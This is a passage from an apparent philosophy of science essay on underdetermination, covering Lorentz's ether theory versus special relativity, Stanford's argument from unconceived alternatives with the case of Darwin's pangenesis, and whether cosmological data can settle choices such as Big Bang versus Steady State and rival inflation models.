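Suppose each arm has length L, one arm points in the direction of the Earth's motion, at speed v, and light moves through the ether at speed c. On the way out, the light has to catch up with a retreating mirror, which takes L/(c − v). On the way back, the apparatus moves toward the light, so the trip takes L/(c + v). The round trip takes (2L/c)/(1 − v²/c²). In the other arm, the mirror moves sideways while the light is in flight, so the light follows a slanted path through the ether. That round trip takes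 (2L/c)/√(1 − v²/c²), which is slightly shorter. Michelson overlooked the slant in 1881.

The Earth's speed is a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so v²/c² is a hundred-millionth. The light in the first arm should therefore fall behind by about 11 metres divided by a hundred million, or 0.11 micrometres. A quarter turn of the apparatus swaps the arms and reverses the lag, so the total change is 0.22 micrometres. That is 0.4 of a wavelength of yellow light, so the pattern should shift by 0.4 of a fringe.

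Michelson and Morley (1887), in *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether*, reported that the shift was certainly less than a twentieth of the expected value and probably less than a fortieth. Because the expected shift grows with the square of the Earth's speed through the ether, a fortieth corresponds to a speed of less than 5 kilometres per second.

### How Lorentz's theory hides the ether

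George FitzGerald in 1889 and Lorentz in 1892 independently suggested that bodies contract in the direction of their motion through the ether, by the factor √(1 − v²/c²). Multiplying L by this factor in the first arm makes the two round-trip times equal. At the Earth's speed, an 11-metre arm would shorten by about 55 nanometres, and a ruler laid beside it would shrink in the same proportion.

The philosopher Karl Popper called the contraction an auxiliary hypothesis that merely rescued the theory and had no testable consequences of its own. Michel Janssen recounts in *Reassessing Lorentz's theory for the electrodynamics of moving bodies* (1995) that Grünbaum showed Popper was wrong. If bodies contract but nothing else changes, light still takes longer to make a round trip when the apparatus moves faster. In an apparatus with one long arm and one short one, the fringes should then shift as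 the Earth's speed through the ether changes. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike looked for this shift in 1932 and did not find it. Contraction alone fails their test, but Lorentz's mature theory passes because it also makes moving clocks run slow.

Lorentz built that theory around a mathematical result about Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism. Let x₀ and t₀ be position and true time for someone at rest in the ether, and let γ stand for 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Lorentz defined new quantities for a system moving at speed v:

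x′ = γ(x₀ − vt₀)

t′ = γ(t₀ − vx₀/c²)

In empty space, Maxwell's equations have the same form in the new quantities as in the old ones. Physicists call laws with this property *Lorentz invariant*. Lorentz called t′ "local time" and at first treated it as an aid to calculation.

The mathematics alone does not determine what rods and clocks do. As the philosopher Clara Bradley explains in *The Non-Equivalence of Einstein and Lorentz* (2019), Lorentz added the physical assumption that when a body starts moving through the ether, its particles rearrange themselves so that the body and its fields look the same in the new quantities as they did at rest in the old ones. This requires the forces that hold matter together to be Lorentz invariant too.

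On a spaceship moving through the ether at 0.6 times the speed of light, rods shrink to 0.8 of their length at rest, and clocks run at 0.8 of their rate at rest. If the ship is really 4 light-seconds long (a light-second is the distance light travels in a second), the crew measure it as 5 because their rods have shrunk.

The crew send a flash from the rear to a mirror at the front. Relative to the ship, the flash moves forward at 0.4 times the speed of light, so it takes 10 seconds to arrive. It returns at 1.6 times the speed of light, in 2.5 seconds. The slow clock at the rear advances 10 seconds during the 12.5-second round trip, so the crew conclude that light covered 10 light-seconds in 10 seconds, the same speed someone at rest in the ether would find.

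To detect that the outward trip took longer, they need a second clock at the front, set to agree with the one at the rear. If they synchronize the clocks with light, assuming that it travels equally fast both ways, they will set the front clock to 5 seconds when the flash arrives. The rear clock then reads 8 seconds, so the front clock is 3 seconds behind, which is exactly enough to hide the difference between the two trips. Moving a clock slowly from the rear to the front gives the same setting, because the extra motion changes its rate.

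The same calculation for any speed and distance gives Lorentz's formulas for x′ and t′. A true distance of x₀ − vt₀ from the rear of the ship measures γ times as much with shrunken rods, and the clock there reads t′ because it is both slow and wrongly set. Einstein derived the same formulas by assuming that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion and that the speed of light does not depend on the speed of its source.

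Even the contraction looks mutual. Suppose the ship passes a rod that is 5 light-seconds long and at rest in the ether. The crew mark on the ship where the rod's ends are when their clocks show the same time. Since their forward clock is behind, they mark the forward end 3 seconds late, when the ship has moved 1.8 light-seconds along the rod. The marks are really 3.2 light-seconds apart, but the crew measure 4 because their rulers are contracted. So they find that the stationary rod has shrunk to 0.8 of its length, just as someone at rest in the ether would find for a rod on the ship.

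### What the theories disagree about

For Lorentz, the ship's front clock is wrong. He held that two distant events either happen at the same time or don't, but nobody can find out which, because nobody can tell who is at rest in the ether. Einstein held that two observers moving relative to each other can disagree about whether distant events are simultaneous, and both be right.

The theories also differ about why moving rods are shorter. In Lorentz's theory, motion through the ether changes the forces between a rod's particles, and those forces pull the rod into a shorter shape. On the usual reading of Einstein's theory, the rod measures shorter without being squeezed, because observers in relative motion measure it along different directions in *spacetime*, the four-dimensional combination of space and time that the mathematician Hermann Minkowski introduced in 1908.

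Einstein opened his 1905 paper with another example. Moving a magnet past a wire loop produces the same current as moving the loop past the magnet at the same relative speed. In Lorentz's theory, the cause of the current depends on which object is moving through the ether, whereas in Einstein's the two cases are one event that two observers describe differently.

### Whether the ether is surplus

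Newton's absolute space also had an undetectable state of rest, and physicists eventually did without absolute space. Norton treats the ether's state of rest the same way. He says most physicists judged it "physically superfluous structure", which would mean that Lorentz's and Einstein's theories are variants of a single theory.

A comparison of the two spacetimes seems to support him. Mathematicians can compare how much structure two objects have by checking which changes leave each one unchanged. Rotating a blank disc leaves it the same, but rotating a disc with a mark on its edge moves the mark, so the marked disc has more structure. Shifts and rotations leave both Lorentz's space and time and Minkowski's spacetime unchanged. The transformations between observers moving at different speeds leave only Minkowski's spacetime unchanged, so it has strictly less structure.

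Bradley replies that deleting the ether's state of rest from Lorentz's theory is not enough to turn it into Einstein's. The deletion leaves neo-Newtonian spacetime, in which all observers still agree on which events are simultaneous and velocities still add in the ordinary way. If light moves at speed c for one observer, it moves at c − v for another who chases it at speed v. But Maxwell's equations allow only one speed for light in empty space, so they can't hold for both observers, and without the ether nothing determines which observer they hold for. Einstein also had to change what simultaneity means.

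Lorentz's ether also causes the contractions that keep it hidden, whereas Newton's absolute space has no effect on whether anyone can detect it. Bradley therefore argues that something undetectable is superfluous only if the theory still works without it.

One way around this is to describe Lorentz's spacetime mathematically as Minkowski's with one state of motion marked as "rest", and then erase the mark. Bradley accepts the mathematics but answers that it misdescribes Lorentz's theory, which starts from Newtonian space and time and uses the ether to explain why moving bodies behave as they do. This is a good reason to count the theories as genuine rivals, but a weaker reason to take the ether seriously today. Someone who is content with Minkowski's spacetime has no contraction left for the ether to cause, so the mark resembles the undetectable beetle that anyone can add to any theory.

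Einstein's theory might still be preferable on grounds of simplicity, since its spacetime has less structure. But mathematicians made this comparison only recently, so it can't be what persuaded physicists at the time. A theory can also be simple in one respect and complicated in another.

### Coincidence or common origin

Janssen (2002), in *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution*, argues for Einstein on the basis of what Lorentz had to assume about matter. Lorentz had to assume that electric forces, the forces that hold a steel rod together, and whatever drives a clock are all Lorentz invariant, or some experiment would reveal the ether. Newtonian space and time give no reason to expect this, and Janssen calls it an "unexplained coincidence" in Lorentz's theory. In special relativity, all the laws are Lorentz invariant because they describe things in the same spacetime. Janssen compares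 this argument to inferring a common cause, as a teacher might infer a shared source for two essays with the same odd mistakes.

Bayes's rule shows how such an argument can matter even though the theories make the same predictions. Suppose a physicist gives even odds to Newtonian and Minkowski spacetime, and thinks that in Newtonian spacetime each of five kinds of force has an independent one-in-two chance of being Lorentz invariant. The chance that all five are invariant is then 1/32 in Newtonian spacetime, whereas in Minkowski spacetime they are certain to be. A physicist who learns that all five are invariant should therefore favour Minkowski spacetime by 32 to 1. Lorentz's finished theory also predicts this result with certainty, but only because it adds to Newtonian spacetime the assumption that all five are invariant, which had a probability of 1/32.

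The number depends heavily on what counts as "independent". Around 1900 many physicists hoped to show that all matter and all forces were electromagnetic. If they had been right, the invariance of Maxwell's equations would have extended to all other physical laws, and Lorentz too could have explained their shared invariance by a common origin. They were wrong, because nuclear forces are not electromagnetic.

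Some philosophers also think Janssen has the explanation backwards. Harvey Brown and Oliver Pooley argue that spacetime has Minkowski's structure because the laws are Lorentz invariant. If so, spacetime can't explain why the laws all share this invariance, and the coincidence is as puzzling in Einstein's theory as in Lorentz's. Bradley thinks Einstein's theory explains more on either view, because its laws and spacetime match, while the mismatch in Lorentz's theory prevents either from explaining the other. But a better match is a smaller advantage than removing the coincidence would be.

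Duerr and Wolf (2025), in *Cosmic Conundrums, Common Origins, and Omnivorous Constraints*, accept that tracing several facts to one origin is a good reason to work on a hypothesis, but deny that it is a good reason to believe it. Janssen supports the method with famous successes, such as Copernicus, Darwin and plate tectonics. Duerr and Wolf object that this is a small sample with no base rate, so we don't know how often scientists reasoned the same way and were wrong. They have a point about the historical record, but the calculation above doesn't rely on that record. Anyone who rejects the calculation has to explain why invariance was likely in Newtonian spacetime.

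### Evidence from elsewhere in physics

Acuña (2013), in *On the Empirical Equivalence Between Special Relativity and Lorentz's Ether Theory*, thinks that only evidence that neither theory entails can objectively settle the choice between them, and that virtues such as simplicity can't. He draws on Laudan and Leplin's argument that a more general theory can pass support to one of two rivals, and on Richard Boyd's argument that a theory's credibility depends partly on how well it fits other well-supported theories.

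Boyd's argument applies most obviously to quantum physics. If light is a continuous wave in an ether, a hot object should give off more and more energy at higher frequencies, but it doesn't. In 1900, Max Planck found a formula that matched the measurements by assuming that matter exchanges energy with light in fixed amounts. In 1905, Einstein proposed that light itself comes in separate units, which are hard to picture as ripples in a medium.

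This evidence counts against Lorentz's picture of the ether and of electrons, but it bears much less on simultaneity. Special relativity also grew out of Maxwell's equations, which have the same problem with radiation from hot objects. A modern follower of Lorentz could adopt quantum laws, require them to be Lorentz invariant, and still keep a single true time. Bohm's interpretation of quantum mechanics gives a reason to keep it.

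Laudan and Leplin's argument makes general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, relevant here. General relativity reduces to special relativity in any region small enough for gravity's effects to be negligible, so its success with Mercury's orbit in 1915 supports special relativity indirectly. Elie Zahar had made a similar argument from Mercury's orbit in 1973, which Janssen flatly rejected. Janssen pointed out that Einstein had to abandon parts of his earlier approach to reach general relativity, including the idea that coordinates directly represent readings of rods and clocks. Lorentz knew about the Mercury result and still believed in the ether and absolute simultaneity for the rest of his life.

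Lorentz's stubbornness doesn't show that the evidence was irrelevant, and general relativity does contain Minkowski's spacetime as a special case. But we can also add an undetectable true time to general relativity, and Mercury's orbit supports the versions with and without it equally. General relativity therefore favours Einstein over Lorentz only if we already have a reason to leave out the true time.

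### How physicists chose

*Medición científica y el caso de Einstein contra Lorentz* (Aguilar Sandoval, 2022) reports that by 1911 the leading German-speaking physicists, including Planck, Arnold Sommerfeld and Max Born, had sided with Einstein. The Mercury result came four years later, so it can't explain their choice, though it might justify it. The Michelson–Morley experiment can't explain their choice either, since both theories predict its result.

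Historians still disagree about what persuaded physicists to adopt special relativity. Aguilar Sandoval considers the conflict between Lorentz's theory and early quantum physics the most convincing explanation so far, and adds another based on measurement. In the late nineteenth century, estimates of the distance to the Sun still differed by about 1.5 million miles, and astronomers knew that the Earth's rotation, their standard of time, was slowing. Measurements of the speed of light, by contrast, agreed closely across very different methods. Einstein built his theory on the speed of light, the most stable of these quantities, and let lengths and times vary so that it stayed constant. This helps explain why his theory lasted, though Lorentz's fits the same measurements.

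Lorentz held that a field has to be a state of something, so there must be an ether for electric and magnetic fields to exist in. Janssen thinks this argument is much better than its reputation and notes that philosophers still use a version of it to argue that spacetime is a thing in its own right. Duhem also rejected relativity. He had relied on good sense to end disputes that logic leaves open, but his own good sense did not favor the new theory. In a 1915 book on German science, he complained that it sacrificed common-sense ideas of space and time to algebra.

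Lorentz's theory is the kind of rival that Kitcher asked for. Lorentz developed most of it before Einstein published anything on the subject, and it explained in its own way why the search for the ether failed. The last piece was Poincaré's suggestion that moving clocks show local time, which Lorentz accepted only after 1905. So at least one important theory has had a serious, empirically equivalent rival. Most physicists nevertheless agreed on Einstein's theory within about six years, without any experiment that could have distinguished the two. The best argument for their choice is that Lorentz's theory needed a coincidence, which makes it improbable to anyone who shares the physicists' sense of what counts as a coincidence.

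## The historical record of unconceived alternatives

Physicists who chose between Lorentz's and Einstein's theories could at least compare the two. Kyle Stanford argues that scientists often cannot make such a comparison, because the serious rival to their theory is an *unconceived alternative*, one that would fit the present evidence well but that nobody has yet thought of. John Stuart Mill had earlier suggested that, besides the hypotheses we know, there are probably a thousand more that our minds cannot conceive (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Kyle Stanford looked for evidence of such rivals in the history of science, first in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001) and then in his book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006).

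### How the argument works

Scientists often settle on a theory by eliminating its rivals, as a detective does with suspects. If one of five guests in a secluded house committed a murder and the evidence clears four of them, the fifth is guilty. *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record* (Magnus, 2009) uses such a case to show that elimination can be reasonable, but the method works only if the list of suspects is complete.

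Suppose the detective allows a 10 percent chance that an unknown intruder did it, and divides the other 90 percent equally among the five guests, giving each 18 percent. Alibis then clear four guests but have no bearing on the fifth guest or the intruder. Clearing the four raises the fifth guest's probability to 18/28, or about 64 percent, but it also raises the intruder's to 10/28, or about 36 percent.

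Stanford thinks that scientists who study remote parts of nature, such as the constitution of matter or the distant history of the Earth, rarely consider every theory their evidence supports. In the past, they accepted a theory after ruling out every alternative they could think of. Later scientists then thought of a very different theory that the earlier evidence had supported about as well. Stanford holds that this happened repeatedly in almost every field. He infers that present scientists are probably missing such theories too, so we should not believe a theory merely because it fits the evidence better than every proposed rival. He calls this argument the *new induction*.

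According to an older argument, the *pessimistic induction*, many successful theories turned out to be false, so today's probably will too. A realist can reply that today's theories have passed much better tests. Magnus points out that this reply doesn't work against Stanford's induction, which is about scientists rather than theories. Scientists can only test the theories that somebody has thought of, and better tests don't supply the ones that are missing.

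An unconceived rival doesn't have to be empirically equivalent to the current theory. Mercury's orbit favoured general relativity over Newton's theory, but astronomers couldn't make that comparison until Einstein had proposed general relativity. Lawrence Sklar calls this kind of underdetermination transient, but Stanford argues that it keeps recurring. When scientists adopt a newly discovered theory, the evidence they then have also supports another that they haven't conceived. Each tie is temporary, but at any given time the current theory is probably tied with a rival that nobody has thought of.

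Stanford concedes that the evidence supports today's best theories better than any known competitor. Kitcher demands a rival, but nobody can name a theory that nobody has conceived, so Stanford instead offers scientists' track record of failing to conceive of alternatives.

### Inheritance from Darwin to Weismann

Stanford's main case is the nineteenth-century search for the mechanism of inheritance, which he also discusses in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2006). In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, called gemmules, which circulate, multiply by dividing and collect in the egg and sperm. In the offspring, gemmules direct the growth of the same parts that shed them in the parent. Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, list what this theory, *pangenesis*, could explain. On this theory, children resemble their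 parents because they receive their parents' gemmules. Changes an animal acquires during its life can pass to its young, as Darwin believed they did, because the altered parts shed gemmules too. Some animals regrow a lost limb because gemmules gather at the wound. An ancestor's trait can reappear after several generations because gemmules can lie dormant.

On this theory, the parent's body produces the child's body through the gemmules. Darwin missed the possibility that parent and child are alike because of a common cause, with both bodies developing from hereditary material passed down the family line. *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations* (Sample, 2015) reports that Stanford found no sign that Darwin had ever considered a common cause and rejected it. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton proposed such a theory in 1875, calling the material the "stirp",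 but it baffled Darwin and won little support.

August Weismann's theory, which he set out at length in an 1892 book, avoided Darwin's oversight and was closer to modern genetics. He held that parents pass on only the "germ-plasm" in their egg and sperm cells, and that changes to the rest of the body are not inherited. But he also thought that the germ-plasm breaks up as an embryo grows, so that different cells receive different pieces of it. Stanford argues that Weismann believed this only because he could not imagine another way for cells to become different. Biologists have since found that nearly all cells keep the full set of genes and use only some of them.

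The common-cause theory was conceivable in 1868, since Galton thought of it only seven years later. Until 1875, Darwin's failure was the kind Stanford describes. After that, Darwin knew of a rival theory but did not see its merits, which is a different kind of failure.

The evidence may not have supported the two theories equally. Stanford says that a common cause offered an equally promising way to explain the facts Darwin considered central, but one of those supposed facts was the inheritance of acquired changes. Pangenesis explains such inheritance directly, while a theory in which hereditary material passes between generations unaffected by the body does not. Anyone who shared Darwin's belief that acquired changes are inherited therefore had a reason to prefer pangenesis, until Weismann removed that reason by denying that they are.

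Pangenesis was also weakly supported. *The Darwin of pangenesis* (2010) reports that Darwin devised it in the 1840s and that it did not fit the newer cell biology of the 1860s. Among Darwin's contemporaries, the critic George Henry Lewes granted that it unified many facts better than earlier attempts had, but objected that every element of it was an inference. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino complained that Darwin had not shown that gemmules exist, attract one another, grow into the right organs or multiply. Darwin publicly called the theory provisional, though he told his friend Joseph Hooker that if it failed, it would someday reappear under another name.

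Novick and Scholl conclude that biologists as a group did not make the mistake Stanford attributes to them, because they would not accept a theory merely for explaining a lot. Stanford can reply that Lewes and Delpino doubted pangenesis without proposing a common cause themselves. That is a fair defence of his claim about what scientists can imagine. But his argument against realism needs cases where the scientific community came to believe the best theory it had, and the reply doesn't show that this was one of them.

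### How Stanford chose his cases

Stanford's book also lists fields where theories changed, and *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* (2022) reproduces the list. In medicine, for example, explanations of disease went from imbalanced humours to bad air to germs, and in optics, theories of light went from particles to waves to quantum theory.

A list like this doesn't show how often scientists miss a serious alternative. Imagine 100 fields that each had one leading theory in 1850, and suppose that scientists later replaced 30 of those theories with ones nobody had conceived of in 1850. A historian who lists only replaced theories will find a missed alternative in every entry, whether the number replaced was 5, 30 or 90. To estimate the rate, the historian would have to choose fields without knowing whether their theories had been replaced.

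Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections*, makes a similar complaint about Laudan's list of successful but false theories, which supports the pessimistic induction. He says Laudan picked the examples to argue against realism, but admits the objection may not apply to Stanford. Magnus thinks Stanford has an advantage here, because a definite number of scientists lived between 1800 and 1850, while it is unclear how we would count the theories they considered. A random sample of scientists is therefore possible in principle, but Darwin, Galton and Weismann are not one, and all three worked on the same problem within a few decades. Stanford's defenders can say that only detailed case studies reveal what a scientist failed to imagine. But such studies take a lot of work, so his strongest evidence covers very little of science.

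Mizrahi mainly argues that Stanford's reasoning undermines itself. Philosophers have regularly failed to foresee serious objections to their theories, as behaviourists failed to foresee Noam Chomsky's argument that reinforcement can't explain how children learn language. By parallel reasoning, we should not believe today's philosophical theories, including antirealism.

Stanford could reply that realism is a philosophical theory too, so the parallel argument counts against both. Mizrahi answers that realists reject Stanford's induction, so they don't have to accept the parallel one. This shows that realists are consistent, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to reject the induction. A person can also stop believing in gluons without adopting any general philosophy of science.

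### What counts as a missed alternative

The induction requires that the evidence of the day supported the unconceived theory about as well as the accepted one. Magnus tests this with the example of special relativity in 1785. The observations of the time could not distinguish it from Newton's mechanics, because everything observed moved too slowly for the difference to show. But physicists in 1785 had no reason to take relativity seriously, and Magnus thinks they could have dismissed it as a sceptical fantasy. In Bayesian terms, the two theories predicted the data equally well, but relativity would have had a very low prior.

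Stanford counts a theory as a serious alternative if an actual scientific community eventually accepts it. Magnus objects that this standard is too broad. If we someday unplugged ourselves from a computer simulation, we would accept that we had been living in one, but that doesn't make the simulation a serious hypothesis today. If it did, we would have to take every sceptical fantasy seriously, which Stanford doesn't want.

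Sample describes two replies that Stanford made in 2009. Stanford said that he chose theorists of inheritance who worked close enough together to share standards of plausibility. He also argued that if changing standards explain why past scientists overlooked later theories, our own standards will probably change too, so we may be overlooking theories that our successors will accept. The second reply gives us good reason not to treat today's sense of plausibility as final. But in making it, Stanford gives up the claim that present evidence supports the missing theories as well as it supports current ones, because a theory's low prior may reflect things we have learned.

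*A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* asks whose standards should decide which alternatives are relevant. If we use our own, abandoned theories such as phlogiston no longer qualify, and the history of chemistry supplies only one missed alternative, the theory we now hold. If we use those of past scientists, we must show that they would have found a later theory plausible, and Stanford's list does not show this. A defender of Stanford can treat the missed alternative as the later theory together with the auxiliary hypotheses that connect it to the older evidence. This helps only if those hypotheses would not have seemed to past scientists to be invented just to save the theory.

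Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, narrow Stanford's argument by distinguishing theories that scientists of a given time could have conceived from theories they could not. Special relativity could not have been conceived in Newton's day. Einstein relied on the idea of a class of equally good frames of reference, which physicists worked out in the 1880s, and on Hippolyte Fizeau's measurements of light in moving water. The theory became conceivable only in the years shortly before Einstein proposed it. Buonocore and colleagues accept that Stanford's argument applies to such periods and to his cases from biology, but they deny that it applies to every change of theory.

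They add that if a theory was inconceivable, scientists did not fail by missing it, and Stanford is left with the old pessimistic induction. But a detective who could not have known about the intruder still accuses the wrong person. If today's physicists lack the mathematics for the next theory, their list of candidates is incomplete, whether or not that is their fault.

### Larger communities and better methods

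Darwin worked largely alone on pangenesis, while thousands of people now study heredity. Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that modern scientific communities explore more alternatives because they are larger, better connected and better organized. Michael Devitt argues that scientists' methods for learning about the unobservable world have steadily improved, with help from technology. *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"* (Muntean, 2022) sets out both objections and Stanford's reply. Stanford agrees that today's communities are better at testing and applying theories. But he thinks they are worse at inventing fundamentally new ones, because professional training, peer review and large, expensive projects make scientists more conservative.

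Both sides describe real changes, but neither has measured how completely a community explores the possible theories. New members may bring few new ideas if they learned from the same textbooks as everyone else. Machines that propose hypotheses could also change how many of the possible theories a community considers.

Magnus gives a reason to expect scientists to miss alternatives that doesn't depend on Stanford's sample. Following Thomas Kuhn, he argues that scientists make progress by sharing a framework and working out its details, and would make none if they waited for someone to survey every alternative. They usually look for a new framework only when the old one runs into problems. If he is right, larger communities will still leave possibilities unexplored while their present framework works well.

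Muntean argues that scientists can rule out some theories without conceiving them. When two theories are closely connected, an alternative to one must also fit the evidence for the other. This reduces the number of possible rivals, but nobody knows by how much, and a new theory that replaced both might still fit all the evidence.

### Where the argument applies

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, accepts that scientists regularly fail to conceive of later theories, but calls the problem a red herring. Realists already had to answer the pessimistic induction, and he thinks the same answer works here. The answer is that parts of our theories can be right even if a better theory will replace the whole. J. J. Thomson, Ernest Rutherford and Niels Bohr had very different theories of the electron, but all three believed it had negative charge, and physicists still do.

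Stanford calls this kind of defence a "pyrrhic victory", because realists can identify the parts that deserved belief only after seeing which ones survived. Chakravartty replies that we can often identify them in advance. We should believe in properties that scientists understand well enough to manipulate systematically, as they do with electric charge. By this test, nobody in 1868 should have believed in gemmules. The test works less well for the early universe, which nobody can manipulate.

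Stanford limits his own argument too. He accepts what scientists say about prehistoric animals and microscopic organisms, but doubts that rocks consist of atoms or that genes exist. Magnus replies that Stanford has to show in each case that scientists rely on eliminating alternatives and have no good reason to think they have considered them all. For example, Stanford doubts that the gravity of distant stars bends light, but astronomers have seen the Sun bend starlight during eclipses, and the Sun is a typical star.

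Genetics provides the most detailed evidence that scientists can reduce their dependence on elimination. Novick and Scholl argue that biologists want not only a good explanation but also independent evidence that the proposed cause exists and can produce the effect. In the 1910s Calvin Bridges found such evidence for chromosomes in flies. When a white-eyed female mates with a red-eyed male, the daughters normally have red eyes and the sons white, because the gene for eye colour is on the X chromosome. But a few daughters have white eyes and a few sons have red. Bridges proposed that the mother's two X chromosomes sometimes fail to separate, so that some eggs carry both and others neither. Under the microscope, the white-eyed daughters did have two X chromosomes and a Y. They had the same parents as the normal flies, but had inherited their mother's eye colour along with both of her X chromosomes.

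In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty traced a heritable change in bacteria to DNA. They extracted DNA from bacteria with a protective capsule and added it to bacteria without one, which then grew capsules and passed the trait on. Sceptics suspected that traces of protein were responsible. In 1946 McCarty and Avery showed that an enzyme that destroys DNA but not protein stopped the effect, and researchers eventually reduced the protein to no more than 0.02 percent. Even then, at a 1954 meeting, the biologist Cooper suggested that the DNA might merely protect an active protein, which would break down once the enzyme removed the DNA.

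The experiments did not eliminate every alternative, but the remaining ones were much more specific than the rivals Darwin had missed. They required an unknown heat-resistant protein that was active in tiny amounts, and biologists could look for it. Later work on chemical marks that affect how cells use their genes has challenged the idea that DNA is the only basis of heredity, but not the finding that changes in DNA can produce inherited differences.

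The historical record therefore supports a fallible estimate of how likely a theory is to have serious unconceived alternatives, and that estimate should vary with the subject. We have good reason to expect such alternatives to theories of what matter ultimately consists of or how the universe began. We have much less reason to expect biologists to find that DNA doesn't carry inherited traits or isn't a double helix. They can cut, copy and build DNA and see what changes, so their confidence no longer depends on having thought of every other theory of heredity.

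## When more data settles the choice and when it cannot

Biologists could settle so much about heredity because they could keep running new experiments. To know whether a tie between theories is transient or permanent, scientists have to predict whether they can get evidence that would break it, and they can be wrong either way.

In the 1950s, cosmologists had two theories that fit the available evidence, and later data settled the choice between them. According to the Big Bang theory, the universe began hot and dense and has thinned out as it expanded. According to the Steady State theory, proposed by Hermann Bondi, Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle in 1948, new matter appears as space expands, so the universe always looks much the same. Both theories fit the observation that galaxies are moving apart, and there was little else to test them on. *The Spectre of Underdetermination in Modern Cosmology*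 (Ferreira, Wolf and Read, 2025) quotes the physicist Jim Peebles, who described the cosmology of that time as a subject with "two or three numbers".

The theories disagreed about the past, which astronomers can observe because light from distant objects left them long ago. By the mid-1960s, counts of radio sources at different distances showed that the universe had changed over time. Astronomers also found much more helium than stars could have made, in the amount that Big Bang calculations implied. And they detected the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the hot early universe, at about 3 degrees above absolute zero, close to what theorists had predicted in the previous decade. Supporters of the Steady State theory tried to repair it, but each result required a separate change, and most cosmologists soon abandoned it.

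### The colours of dinosaurs

In the mid-2000s the philosopher Derek Turner gave the colours of dinosaurs as an example of something scientists would probably never know. What biologists knew about decay and fossilization implied that pigments don't survive for tens of millions of years, so there were theoretical grounds for thinking the evidence was gone.

Some of the evidence had been visible for years in fossil feathers, which contain microscopic bodies that palaeontologists had taken for bacteria. In 2008 Jakob Vinther and colleagues argued that these were melanosomes, the structures in a cell that hold the pigment melanin. In living birds, long, thin melanosomes usually hold black or grey pigment and rounder ones hold reddish-brown. Their shape can survive in a fossil even after the pigment has lost its colour. In 2010 one team used these shapes to infer that the small dinosaur *Sinosauropteryx*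 had a tail with reddish-brown and white stripes, and another worked out the plumage of *Anchiornis*, which was mostly grey and black with a reddish crest.

Turner later admitted that he had lost his bet, but denied that one surprise justifies general optimism about lost evidence. He seems right, because the method works for melanin in well-preserved feathers and some skin but reveals little about most other dinosaurs. Still, the claim that no trace of something survives is as fallible as the theories it relies on.

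### Why inflation models are hard to tell apart

Ferreira and colleagues argue that present cosmology contains ties between theories that are harder to break. According to the theory of cosmic inflation, a field called the inflaton filled space and made it expand enormously in the first fraction of a second. The field's *potential*, V(φ), gives its energy density at each value φ of the field. During inflation, the field moved slowly toward values with less energy, like a ball rolling down a gentle slope. Tiny quantum fluctuations in the field became slight differences in density, which later grew into galaxies. Each model of inflation has a different potential, and usually a different physical origin for it.

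The ripples record only a short stretch of the potential. Ripples of a given size formed when the field had a particular value, and those astronomers can measure formed about 50 to 60 *e-folds* before inflation ended (one e-fold is growth by a factor of e, about 2.718). The ripples visible in the microwave background vary in size by a factor of about 1,000. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 7, so they record about seven e-folds.

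Cosmologists summarize these ripples with a few numbers. The *spectral index*, n_s, describes how their strength depends on their size. If n_s were exactly 1, ripples of every size would be equally strong. The Planck satellite measured 0.9649 ± 0.0042, which means that ripples one-tenth as long have about 8 percent less power. The *tensor-to-scalar ratio*, r, compares the strength of gravitational waves from inflation with that of the density ripples. Nobody has detected these waves, so there is only an upper limit on r.

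In the usual approximation, both numbers depend on the slope V′ and the curvature V″ of the potential at a single value of φ. With M standing for a constant called the reduced Planck mass:

ε = (M²/2)(V′/V)²  and  η = M²V″/V

n_s = 1 − 6ε + 2η  and  r = 16ε

The overall strength of the ripples gives a third equation, which relates V to ε. So even perfect measurements of all three quantities would reveal only the height, steepness and curvature of the potential at one point. Any two potentials that share these values there make the same predictions, however different they are elsewhere. This is the problem of drawing a curve through a finite set of points, except that nobody can measure another point far away. Measuring how n_s changes with the size of the ripples would add a little information about the potential near the same point.

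A well-known catalogue of inflation models listed 118 candidates in its first edition, and Ferreira and colleagues count 283 in a recent update. They add that computers can now generate viable models automatically. *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology* (Wolf and Read, 2025) describes families of simple models that can cover the whole range of n_s and r that observations still allow. Some of them can predict an r far too small for any planned experiment to detect, so failing to find gravitational waves would not rule them out.

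Martin, Ringeval and Vennin, who compiled the catalogue, are more optimistic. In *Cosmic Inflation at the Crossroads* (2024), they compared 287 models and found that the data strongly disfavour more than 40 percent of them. They conclude that data are eliminating models faster than theorists are adding them. They count two models as different if they share a potential but give its adjustable parameters different priors, so the total overstates the variety. But about 20 percent of the models, or nearly 60, remain in the best-supported group.

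Their method also shows that models which can fit the same data may not be equally well supported. Suppose one model spreads its probability evenly over values of r from 0.003 to 0.004, while another spreads it evenly from 0 to 0.1. If astronomers find r = 0.0035, both models fit, but the result favours the first by 100 to 1 because its range is one-hundredth as wide. A model that can be adjusted to match almost anything therefore gains less support from a match. The size of this penalty depends on the priors for the adjustable parameters, and the method doesn't help to choose between two models that make equally narrow predictions over the same range.

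Recent measurements show how much the support for a model can depend on other assumptions. In *Inflation at the End of 2025*, Balkenhol, Camphuis and colleagues (2025) combined several sets of microwave data and found n_s = 0.9682 ± 0.0032 and r below 0.034. This agrees reasonably well with the long-favoured Starobinsky model, in which a change to the law of gravity drives inflation. When they added a map of galaxies from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), n_s rose to 0.9728 ± 0.0029, and the version of the Starobinsky model they tested disagreed with the combined data at 3.9σ. Chance alone produces a discrepancy of 3σ or more about once in 370 tries, and one as large as 3.9σ much less often. The microwave and galaxy data disagree at 2.8σ, so the shift may come from an error in one of them or from a flaw in the standard cosmological model.

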